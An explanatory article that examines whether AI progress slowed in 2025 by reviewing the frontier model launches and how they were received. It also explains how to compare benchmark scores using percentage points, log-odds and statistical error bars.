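# Did AI progress slow in 2025, and when is a new model a modest improvement?

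## The models of 2025 and what it means for progress to slow

The debate over whether AI progress slowed in 2025 concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, build the most capable ones. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability available when it comes out. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, its first GPT model with a new whole number since GPT-4 in March 2023. Many commentators were disappointed and concluded that progress was slowing. Whether they were right depends partly on what "slowing" means, and people in the debate often meant different things by it.

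### How developers build a frontier model

Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer gathers a very large body of text, often with images and video, and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta used more than 30 trillion tokens for Llama 4, over twice as many as for Llama 3, according to the company's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). The model starts as a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, set to random values. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then checks which token actually follows and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. To predict text well, a model has to pick up grammar, a great many facts and some of the reasoning that people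 put into writing.

All this takes an enormous amount of computing power, or compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 specialised chips for 90 to 100 days.

After pretraining, a model only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. So developers train it further, first on examples of good answers and then with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL the model makes several attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Human scores are slow and costly to collect, but in mathematics and programming a computer can do the scoring by checking whether the final answer matches the correct one or the code passes its tests.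 Developers can therefore run RL on a very large scale in these fields. For Grok 4, xAI extended its stock of checkable problems from mostly mathematics and code to many other fields, and xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before they answer, came out of this second stage. The first was OpenAI's o1, in September 2024. OpenAI reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that RL had taught o1 to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the current one failed. Its accuracy rose with the compute used for RL and with the compute the finished model used while working on an answer. Customers could therefore get better answers from the same model by paying for it to run longer.

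OpenAI treated the two stages as separate routes to a better model. In *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), it presented the model as a product of larger pretraining, with broader knowledge but no chain of thought, and expected the two approaches to complement each other. Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) described pretraining as having diminishing returns and said the industry had turned from it towards reasoning. By the middle of the year, the distinction between quick models and reasoning models was fading. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) announced models that could each give near-instant answers or use extended thinking. GPT-5 combined a quick model, a reasoning model and a router that chose between them for each question.

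People mostly compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some benchmarks use exam questions, such as the multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology in GPQA Diamond. Others use pieces of work. In SWE-Bench Pro, the model receives a code repository and has to write a change that solves a realistic problem in it. In GDPval, which covers 44 occupations, human judges compare the model's spreadsheets, presentations and other products with those of professionals.

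A benchmark score depends on the scoring rule as well as the tasks. On the 2024 AIME, a fifteen-question mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, OpenAI reported that o1 averaged 74% with a single attempt at each question. The same model scored 83% on the same exam when it made 64 attempts at each question and the most common answer counted, and 93% when a separate scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. A benchmark also stops separating the best models once they all score near the top. And a high score may not mean much for ordinary work. When OpenAI published GPT-4.5's results, it cautioned that academic benchmarks "don't always reflect real-world usefulness".

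### The main releases from o1 to GPT-5.2

The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a list of AI model release dates. The table below shows the releases from that list that come up most in the argument about whether progress slowed in 2025.

| Date | Model | Developer | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1 (preview) | OpenAI | First reasoning model; the full version followed in December |
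| 27 February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | Larger pretraining, no chain of thought |
| 5 April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Meta | Free to download; Meta only previewed Behemoth, the largest of the family |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | About ten times more compute for RL and for thinking |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | Quick answers or extended thinking in one model |
| 9 July 2025 | Grok 4 | xAI | RL on the scale of pretraining |
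| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | Quick model, reasoning model and router in one product |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | Successor to Gemini 2.5 Pro; in Google's search engine from the first day |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | A third of Opus 4's price per token |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | Aimed at professional work and long tasks |

The list leaves out many releases, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 two days before GPT-5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. Releases came closer together towards the end of the year. On the day Opus 4.5 appeared, the programmer Simon Willison noted that Gemini 3 and a new OpenAI coding model had both come out within the previous week (Willison 2025, *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*).

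Readers can't judge how large a step a model was from its name or its announcement. Developers choose version numbers as they like. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), the head of the coding-tool company Windsurf, an early tester, said that the version number "undersells the jump in intelligence". An endorsement in a launch announcement is weak evidence of a jump, but the ".2" is no evidence either way. The launch announcements were all glowing. OpenAI called GPT-5 a significant leap, xAI used the word "leap" for Grok 4, Pichai, in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, called that model Google's most intelligent, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* called the model the best in the world for coding.

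By December 2026 none of these models is near the frontier. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked second of 148 models at its release and 61st of 240 in a later count, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*. Anthropic followed it in the summer of 2026 with Claude Fable 5 and then with Claude Opus 5, a cheaper model that nearly matched Fable 5, described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. The strongest public models are now Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4.

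### Step size, yearly rate and return on inputs

People who say that AI progress has slowed may mean that each new model improves less on its predecessor, that models improve less over a year regardless of how many are released, or that developers and customers get less for each unit of computing power or each dollar. These measures can move in opposite directions.

The gain over a year equals the average step from one model to the next multiplied by the number of steps that year. Suppose a developer's best model starts at 100 points on an invented scale. In the first year, the developer spends $2 billion and releases one successor, which scores 112. In the second year, it spends $5 billion and releases four models, each 5 points better than the last, finishing at 132.

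| Invented figures | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| New models | 1 | 4 |
| Average step | 12 points | 5 points |
| Gain over the year | 12 points | 20 points |
| Spending | $2 billion | $5 billion |
| Gain per billion dollars | 6 points | 4 points |

The improvement from each model to the next has shrunk by more than half, but the yearly gain has risen by two thirds. A customer who tries every new model in the second year will correctly report four modest improvements in a row, while one who tries only the last of the four will find a bigger change than the year before.

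The same arithmetic applies when the gap between models is long. Nearly 29 months passed between GPT-4 and GPT-5. At the first year's rate of 12 points a year, a model released after 29 months has to be 29 points better than its predecessor to keep pace. An improvement can therefore be the largest in a product's history even though progress has slowed.

We should expect the return in the bottom row to fall even when yearly progress holds up. OpenAI's charts for o1 show accuracy rising smoothly against compute on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent multiplication by the same factor. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. Going from 1 unit to 10 takes 9 extra units, and going from 10 to 100 takes 90, so the gain per extra unit falls to a tenth. A developer that manages one tenfold increase each year still gains 10 points a year.

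To keep improving models through scale, a developer has to keep multiplying its compute. According to Transformer, earlier GPT generations were each roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication that a hundredfold increase every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he considered unrealistic. He thought an increase of that size every three years might be feasible, though capacity would still have to grow about fivefold a year. A company that cannot grow that fast can wait longer between models, accept smaller steps or look for a source of improvement that needs less compute. OpenAI took the last course with GPT-5, which by Epoch AI's estimate used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5 and relied more on reasoning. Using less compute for pretraining doesn't necessarily mean using less overall,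 because experiments, RL and serving customers all draw on the same chips. A "return on compute" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which compute it counts.

For customers, the relevant input is the cost of running a finished model. When it launched o3, OpenAI (2025) reported that it performed better than o1 at the same cost and latency. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reported that GPT-5, with thinking switched on, did better than o3 while producing 50 to 80% fewer tokens. On ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, a preview version of o3 scored 87% in 2024. GPT-5.2 Pro scored just over 90% a year later, at roughly one 390th of the cost according to OpenAI. The score rose by only three or four points, but the lower cost may matter more than the score to customers who could not afford the earlier system.

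### Slower than when, and on what scale

Progress slows when its rate falls below that of an earlier period, so whether it slowed in 2025 depends on which period is the baseline. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the best model available scores 100 at the start of 2023, 104 a year later, 118 at the start of 2025 and 128 at the start of 2026. The yearly gains are 4, 14 and 10. Progress in 2025 was then slower than in 2024, faster than in 2023, and slightly faster than the average of those two years, which is 9.

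GPT-5's name similarly invited comparison with GPT-4, but OpenAI had released many models in between. GPT-5 replaced five of them in ChatGPT, including o3, which was less than four months old. The improvement was smaller for people who had used o3 every day than for people who were comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4, or for users who had never paid for a reasoning model and first used one in August 2025.

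Even over a fixed period, whether progress appears to slow can depend on how it is measured. Suppose three models, released a year apart, answer 80%, 90% and 95% of a benchmark's questions correctly. The yearly gain in accuracy falls from 10 percentage points to 5, but the error rate halves each year, from 20% to 10% to 5%, which is a steady pace. I know of no neutral way to choose between these two measures in general.

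Someone who checks every answer by hand anyway gains little from the last 5 points, while someone who hopes to stop checking cares mostly about the errors.

The measured size of an improvement also depends on the choice of tasks. When OpenAI asked people to compare anonymous answers from o1-preview and the older GPT-4o, they preferred o1-preview by a wide margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some language tasks. In OpenAI's published results, GPT-4.5 beat o3-mini, a small reasoning model released four weeks earlier, by 85.1% to 81.1% on a test of knowledge in many languages. But on the AIME, a mathematics exam, GPT-4.5 scored 36.7% and o3-mini scored 87.3%.

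## How the flagship launches of 2025 were received

Most people form their view of a new model at its launch, from the developer's presentation, early reviews, press coverage and a few tries of their own. Their impressions reflect many qualities that benchmarks miss, such as tone, reliability on messy questions and how pleasant the product is to use. In *GPT-5*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford compares this kind of judgement to wine tasting. Good tasters notice things that formal tests miss, but tasters disagree with one another, and most people can't tell a $5 wine from a $500 one.

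The reaction to a launch depends as much on what people expected as on the model. When OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, the results far exceeded expectations. Wildeford recalls that the public release four months later seemed underwhelming, partly because the demonstration had raised hopes so high.

People can also overrate a new model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, and many people concluded in alarm that China had caught up with the United States. In *GPT-5*, one of his long surveys of AI news, Zvi Mowshowitz judges that R1 was a good but ordinary model, well behind the frontier. He thinks it impressed people partly because of a misleading story that it had cost only six million dollars, and partly because its app showed users the model's chain of thought.

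### GPT-4.5

OpenAI tried to lower expectations when it released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that it was the first model that felt to him like talking to a thoughtful person, but he warned in the same post that it was giant and expensive and "won't crush benchmarks" (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *On GPT-4.5*). A shortage of chips limited it at first to subscribers paying $200 a month. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens, thirty times the price of GPT-4o and five times that of o1 (Willison, 2025, *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*).

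OpenAI wrote in its technical paper that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model", then deleted the line within hours, Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* for Fortune. The line mattered beyond marketing because OpenAI had made safety commitments that covered only frontier models.

The press reacted coolly to GPT-4.5. Kahn wrote that the model already lagged its competitors, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released the same week. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of large language models, called it "a nothing burger", and an anonymous expert quoted by Ars Technica called it a "lemon". Two former OpenAI employees told Kahn that the company had originally meant the model to be GPT-5, but that it never showed a large enough improvement across the board. If OpenAI had kept that name, the reception would presumably have been much worse.

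Heavy users of GPT-4.5 were divided. The economist Tyler Cowen was more positive than almost anyone else he had read, and saw the improvement as aesthetic. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, at first thought the step resembled the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, in that everything was about 20% better but no single improvement stood out. He then published unlabeled answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 to five prompts and asked readers to choose between them. Readers preferred GPT-4's answers on four of the five. Mowshowitz tried the test and picked GPT-4 three times.

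Five prompts are too few to rank two models, but the result should lower anyone's confidence in first impressions of writing quality. Karpathy wrote soon afterwards that there was an "evaluation crisis". He no longer trusted the main benchmarks, and he worried that the informal testing he had turned to instead left too much room for confirmation bias.

OpenAI's own testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o in 57 to 63% of comparisons, depending on the type of question. People remember the launch of GPT-4 as a shock, but Nathan Labenz, a commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes, recalled that it had beaten GPT-3.5 by only 70 to 30. The two tests used different questions, so the results are only roughly comparable, but they differ much less than the receptions of the two models did.

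### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. The announcement featured a high score on LMArena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models' answers, but the score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta did not release. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the results fake in *Llama 4* (Interconnects, 2025). He found the experimental version's tone juvenile and thought it was damaging the reputation of the released model, which seemed quite smart to him.

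In a statement that Willison reproduced, LMArena responded that Meta should have made clear it had customised the model to please voters. The site also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the model gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In Meta's defence, Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. LMArena ranked the downloadable version below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time. A user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place.

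Some of the disappointment had little to do with capability. Llama 2 and Llama 3 had been the standard models for academics and for hobbyists who run models at home. Both groups wanted a range of sizes, and the new models needed more memory than many of these users had. Lambert considered the benchmark scores solid but thought Llama had lost its place as the standard open model.

Later events supported the harsh verdict on Meta. Lockwood reports in *Llama 4* that Meta abandoned Behemoth, the largest model in the family, because it performed poorly. But the launch was weak evidence about the field as a whole, because Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro less than two weeks earlier, which Lambert already rated above Behemoth.

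### GPT-5

OpenAI, by contrast, raised expectations for GPT-5. In January 2025 Altman wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Shortly before the launch on 7 August, he posted a picture from a Star Wars film. In the launch presentation, he compared GPT-3 to a high-school student, GPT-4o to perhaps a college student, and GPT-5 to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything".

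Marcus recounts in *GPT-5* that users were posting the model's mistakes within hours of its release. Programmers on the forum Hacker News criticized in detail a demonstration in which the model had built an explanation of the Bernoulli effect, a principle of fluid flow. On the betting site Polymarket, OpenAI's chance of having the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% in an hour. This drop is a sign, as Marcus says, of how far the company's standing had fallen, but it is weaker evidence about the pace of progress, because the bet was on whether OpenAI would be ahead of its rivals three weeks later.

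Many of GPT-5's problems lay in the product. The router that chose between its quick model and its reasoning model worked badly at first. The academic Ethan Mollick, quoted by Willison, complained that people who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst. In a combined ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, GPT-5 came first when set to think the most, but below GPT-4.1, the model it was replacing, when set to think the least. OpenAI had also warned that free users might wait a few days for full reasoning, so the largest group of users judged GPT-5 on its first day without the part that scored best.

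OpenAI also withdrew its older models without warning, and several thousand people successfully petitioned to get GPT-4o back. Altman later admitted the company had "totally screwed up" the launch.

Within about two weeks of the launch, New Scientist reported that GPT-5's modest gains suggested AI progress was slowing, the New Yorker asked what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Much of the criticism concerned the name. The computer scientist John Licato, quoted in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), expected the model to be better than its predecessors but disappointing for such a big version number, and suggested "GPT-4.2". The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2025) thought the model continued the steady improvement of the previous two or three years, and attributed the backlash to the "5" and to the way Altman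 and his colleagues had talked.

Lambert took a similar view of the model itself in Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*, calling it a solid step along the trend but nothing like a step change. He also noted that it had ranked first in every category on LMArena. GPT-5 was therefore leading two broad rankings while commentators were citing it as evidence of stagnation.

The verdict spread to people who had hardly used the model. Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy in Washington, wrote that people there were asking him what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure", although he didn't think it was one. Two days after the launch, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong. Shortly afterwards, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chips to China. Mowshowitz doubts that the launch changed policy much, since Sacks and his allies had already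 wanted to move policy in that direction for months.

### Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5

Reception improved in November 2025, when reviewers praised both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. About two weeks after Gemini 3 appeared, Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI to improve ChatGPT. In August, the commentator Daniel Eth had suggested that once a rival released a better model, the story could quickly change from AI hitting a wall to OpenAI losing its lead.

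GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro launched only fifteen weeks apart, which is hardly enough time for progress across the field to stall and recover. Different expectations seem a better explanation for the difference in reception. Neither November model had a name people had been waiting for since 2023, and neither company made customers give up a favourite older model on launch day.

Favorable reactions to a new model are no more precise than unfavorable ones about how much it has improved. Willison had early access to Opus 4.5 and used it over a weekend for a large rewrite of one of his programs. When his access ran out, he went back to the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that he kept working at the same pace. He thought the new model was excellent but struggled to name a task that it could do and its predecessor could not.

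### The case that progress had slowed

The critics of August 2025 had arguments that didn't depend on a bad launch. The computer scientist Cal Newport, who wrote the New Yorker article, summarised his argument in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* and in an NPR interview, NSPR's *Bubbling questions about the limitations of AI* (2025). In 2020 researchers had published a curve that predicted how much language models would improve as they got larger. GPT-3 and GPT-4 matched the curve, and the industry came to expect that making models larger still would bring more big improvements. Newport argues that some time after GPT-4, the gains from size flattened for every company.

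Developers then turned to post-training, the stage that follows pretraining. Newport compares pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up, which gets more out of the engine but won't turn a sedan into a sports car. By this account, the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 improved a lot on particular benchmarks but became only slightly more useful in general. Marcus told Newport that he didn't hear many companies saying the 2025 models were a lot more useful to them than the 2024 models.

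Marcus's argument is about the kind of improvement. He holds that neural networks handle cases that resemble their training data but fail unpredictably on others, a weakness he first demonstrated in experiments in 1998. He cites an Arizona State University study, published the week GPT-5 came out, which found that chain-of-thought reasoning broke down when a problem differed enough from the training data. GPT-5 still broke the rules of chess and mislabelled the parts of objects in pictures. If the weakness is built into the method, more data and computing power will not remove it, and developers will need to add explicit, symbolic models of the world.

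Marcus calls GPT-5 perhaps a "moderate quantitative improvement". He uses "wall" to mean progress on some dimensions and none on others, so a rising average score does not refute his claim. Refuting it would require evidence that models had become reliable on problems unlike those in their training.

In an essay that the University of Edinburgh republished as *GPT-5*, the computer scientist Michael Rovatsos based his argument on GPT-5's router, which he considered the main technical innovation. He compared it with 1990s work on programs that decide how much more thinking a problem is worth. Companies that build on language models were already using similar tricks to make them more reliable. If OpenAI now needed them too, he wrote, that might be an admission that the models themselves could not improve much further. He speculated that GPT-5 Thinking merely queried existing models repeatedly.

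That speculation is the weakest part of his argument. OpenAI described the quick model and the reasoning model as parts of GPT-5 that replaced its earlier models, and planned to merge the two into one. Saving computing power on easy questions also makes sense for a company with hundreds of millions of users, whether or not its best models are still improving.

In passages of the Financial Times article that Mowshowitz quotes, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, said that people had expected something totally new from GPT-5 and had not got it. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at Princeton, found its performance mid-tier across tasks but praised its speed and low cost. He thought AI companies were coming to accept that they were building infrastructure for products. The article also quoted Altman saying that chatbots were "not going to get much better". He had added that the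 underlying models were still improving rapidly, so he probably meant that chatbots had little room left to improve at ordinary conversation.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that recent progress had been "surprisingly slow" (The Decoder, *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*). Critics can fairly cite this, since Pachocki sees models and experiments that outsiders do not. But he was comparing progress with his own expectations, which were probably higher than most people's. In the same remarks he forecast "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", and a company launching a product has reason to make the future sound better than the recent past.

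### The replies

In Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, the journalist Garrison Lovely argues that the press compared GPT-5 with rival models that were a few months old, whereas in 2023 it had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. ChatGPT's first model descended from one released nearly a year earlier, and GPT-3 was 34 months older than GPT-4. By 2025 several companies were releasing models almost as soon as they had trained them, so no single release could improve as much on what people already had. Lovely argues that GPT-5 was a massive step up from GPT-4, and on one combined benchmark score it got 69 out of 100 to GPT-4's 25.

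Lovely had once shared the critics' view, writing in June 2024 that he had seen only marginal improvements since GPT-4. By January 2025 he had changed his mind, and explained in *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* that the largest gains were now in fields such as advanced science, where most users would never notice them. In his reply to the critics, he still allows that GPT-5 "might represent a relative slowdown" compared with the earlier pace.

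He also objected to the reporting. The Financial Times had quoted Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, saying that it made sense for people to focus more on applications than on AGI. It left out his next sentence, in which he said the technology was still advancing very rapidly. The newspaper restored the sentence after Brundage complained.

Comparing GPT-5 with its rivals made sense for someone choosing which model to pay for, but it was a mistake to treat a small lead over those rivals as a small gain over time. When several companies are all improving quickly, the newest model may be only slightly ahead of its competitors and still far ahead of anything from the year before.

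Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4 also has a weakness, because it doesn't show when in the 29 months between them the gain came. If most of it arrived with o1 and o3, progress could have been fast until the spring of 2025 and slow afterwards. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes, claimed that the jump in usefulness from GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to o3 in April 2025 was bigger than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and that people who inferred a slowdown from GPT-5 were fooling themselves. He gave no measurement, and the year he described ended before GPT-5 was released. If his claim is right, it is good evidence that progress didn't stall after GPT-4, but little evidence about the summer of 2025.

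The releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 explain why the GPT-5 launch felt flat. Wildeford had heard rumours that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 for the GPT-5 name at different times. He thought o1 would have deserved it most because it introduced a new way to improve models. Lovely made the same case for o3. If OpenAI had used the name for either model, people might remember a large leap followed by a modest update, even though the technology would have been the same.

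Wildeford judged GPT-5 a small step at the frontier but a large one for ordinary users. Its benchmark results were roughly in line with earlier trends, and specialists in mathematics and election forecasting whom he trusted saw little improvement. But he estimated that about 98% of ChatGPT's users paid nothing. Those users now had a faster model that made fewer factual errors, and they no longer had to know the difference between 4o and o4-mini.

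Wildeford did not know whether the gains in mathematics and programming would carry over to work that is harder to check, which is the question that matters most to Marcus and Newport. He found that GPT-5's writing got worse with longer reasoning. Benchmarks tend to cover the same easily checked tasks that suit reinforcement learning, so scores may overstate how much models have improved in general.

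### Which predictions held

Marcus predicted that GPT-5 would not stay ahead for more than a couple of months. Gemini 3 Pro arrived a little over three months after GPT-5, so he was nearly right. He admitted that he had been wrong about the name, because he had expected OpenAI to save "GPT-5" for something remarkable.

Progress over the following year contradicted Newport's suggestion that AI might not get much better for a while. He had told NPR that models were not good enough to take charge of software, and that he didn't see how they would automate much white-collar work in the near future. By the spring of 2026, coding agents, which let a model write, run and correct programs largely on its own, were perhaps the most important AI technology of the moment, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*. They were making a great deal of money and speeding up AI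 research. Newport did foresee that companies would put more effort into tools built for particular jobs, and coding agents are an example. His broader forecast, that mass unemployment from AI was unrealistic within five years, runs until 2030.

Rovatsos had suggested more tentatively that language models might be close to their limit. They kept improving, and the strongest systems of December 2026 are still built around them. It is still disputed whether language models can reach AGI without the additions Marcus wants.

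Wildeford's forecasts did better, perhaps because he mostly extended existing trends. He expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to end 2025 with combined annualised revenue of $32 billion, almost twice what forecasters had projected at the start of the year. OpenAI reported reaching about $20 billion and Anthropic about $9 billion, so the total was close to his forecast once xAI's much smaller revenue is included. He also kept his median date for AGI at 2033 because he thought GPT-5 was in line with the trend.

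## Comparing two models on one benchmark

Alex Wilkins reported in New Scientist that on many benchmarks GPT-5 had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. When Obsolete asked him which benchmarks he meant, he named two. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 scored 86%, while GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3 solved none, GPT-4 solved 67% and GPT-5 solved 93.4%.

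Both of GPT-5's gains are clearly smaller in percentage points, but on HumanEval another common measure reverses the order.

### Three scales for the same gain

The simplest scale for comparing two models' scores is the difference in percentage points. A second is the share of the old model's errors that the new model removes, which is the percentage-point gain divided by the old model's error rate. The third is the difference in log-odds. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly has odds of 9 to 1, and one that answers 95% correctly has odds of 19 to 1. The log-odds of a score p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).

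| Improvement | Percentage points | Errors removed | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 5 | 5% | 0.75 |
| 50% to 60% | 10 | 20% | 0.41 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 50% | 0.75 |

The step from 90% to 95% is half the size of the step from 50% to 60% in percentage points, but almost twice the size in log-odds.

Percentage points work well when every extra success is worth the same. If a company gives a model 1,000 support requests and its staff redo the failures, going from 50% to 60% means they redo 100 fewer requests, and going from 90% to 95% means they redo 50 fewer. The share of errors removed is more useful when failures are serious and already rare, but it works badly when scores are low. A model that goes from 5% to 10% on very hard problems solves twice as many but removes only about a twentieth of the errors.

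Log-odds are better for comparing gains from different starting scores when the score is meant to measure an underlying ability. In the statistical models that test designers commonly use, the chance of answering a question correctly follows an S-shaped curve as ability rises, so the same increase in ability changes a score more in the middle of the range than near either end. Converting scores to log-odds makes the curve straight if all the questions are equally hard, and roughly straight if they are not. But a score of 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds. GPT-3 scored zero on HumanEval, so the size of GPT-4's gain there is undefined. Log-odds also need care with multiple-choice tests, where guessing alone will get some answers right.

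On HumanEval, GPT-4 made 67% fewer errors than GPT-3, and GPT-5 made 80% fewer than GPT-4. By this measure, GPT-5 was the bigger step on HumanEval, which is one of Wilkins's two examples.

### How much of a difference is noise

GPQA Diamond, the science benchmark, has only 198 questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests treating a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of questions that its makers could have written. A model's score is then an estimate of how it would do on the whole pool. When each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

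SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the score and n the number of questions. For a score of 85% on 198 questions this gives 2.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so it runs from roughly 80% to 90%. Halving the interval would take four times as many questions.

A comparison between two models includes the sampling error of both. If all we have is two separate scores, the standard error of the difference is

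SE(A − B) = √( SE(A)² + SE(B)² )

For scores of 85% and 88%, the standard error of the difference is 3.4 points, so a gap would have to reach almost 7 points to pass the usual test of significance. Epoch AI measured 87% for Grok 4, 85% for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, and 82% for o3. These scores don't establish an order among the four models or show that they were equally good. Grok 4's lead over GPT-5 is about four questions. The confidence interval for the gain from o3 to GPT-5 runs from about −4 to +10 points, so the change could be anything from a small decline to a large improvement.

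Comparing the models question by question can narrow the interval. Since both models answered the same questions, we can subtract one model's result from the other's on each question, which gives 1, 0 or −1, and work with those differences:

SE(A − B), paired = √( Var(A − B) / n )

Suppose model A gets 168 of the 198 questions right and model B gets 174, or 85% and 88%. If B gets every question right that A does, plus six more, the paired standard error is 1.2 points. The gap is two and a half times the standard error, so B is very probably better. But B might instead get 18 questions right that A misses, while A gets 12 right that B misses. The totals are the same, but the paired standard error is now 2.8 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance. Published averages don't show which case applies, so Miller asks developers to report the paired differences too.

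How much pairing helps depends on how often the two models agree. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, checked this on more than 100,000 pairs of models. With one answer per question, the paired standard error on many benchmarks was about equal to the ordinary standard error of a single model's score. If that holds for GPQA Diamond, the paired standard error is about 2.5 points, and a 3-point gap is still usually too small to show which model is better.

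Much of the remaining noise arises because a model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Averaging several attempts at each question reduces this noise. Wang calculates that on HumanEval's 164 questions, a typical pair of models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points to be told apart from their separate scores. Comparing the models question by question lowers this to 8 points, and averaging repeated attempts as well lowers it to 2 to 4 points. Scores of 85% and 88% can therefore distinguish two models, but usually only when both methods are used.

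Some benchmarks are noisier than you would expect from their number of questions, because the questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, asks many questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of them wrong. Miller found that allowing for this grouping tripled the standard error.

Few published comparisons take this much care. *evalci* (2026), a paper about software for comparing test results, notes that when the same model is tested twice, its scores can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Even when researchers report standard errors, these are typically 40 to 60% too small, according to a 2026 study by Messing cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

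### Full benchmarks, wrong answer keys and leaked questions

Once the best models answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, the benchmark is saturated, and more attempts can't make it useful for comparing them. On 1 September 2026, the top three models in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* ranking scored 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. One question is about half a percentage point, so first and third place were about a question and a half apart. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on one effort setting and 96.1% on another. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models, and Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its combined index in September.

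GPQA Diamond lasted longer than most benchmarks. Researchers wrote it in late 2023, and a speaker for Epoch AI, in a discussion of whether benchmarks are doomed, said it was saturated about two years later. By May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) described all benchmarks of this type as obsolete, meaning those with text-only questions that are easy to grade and take human experts a few hours at most.

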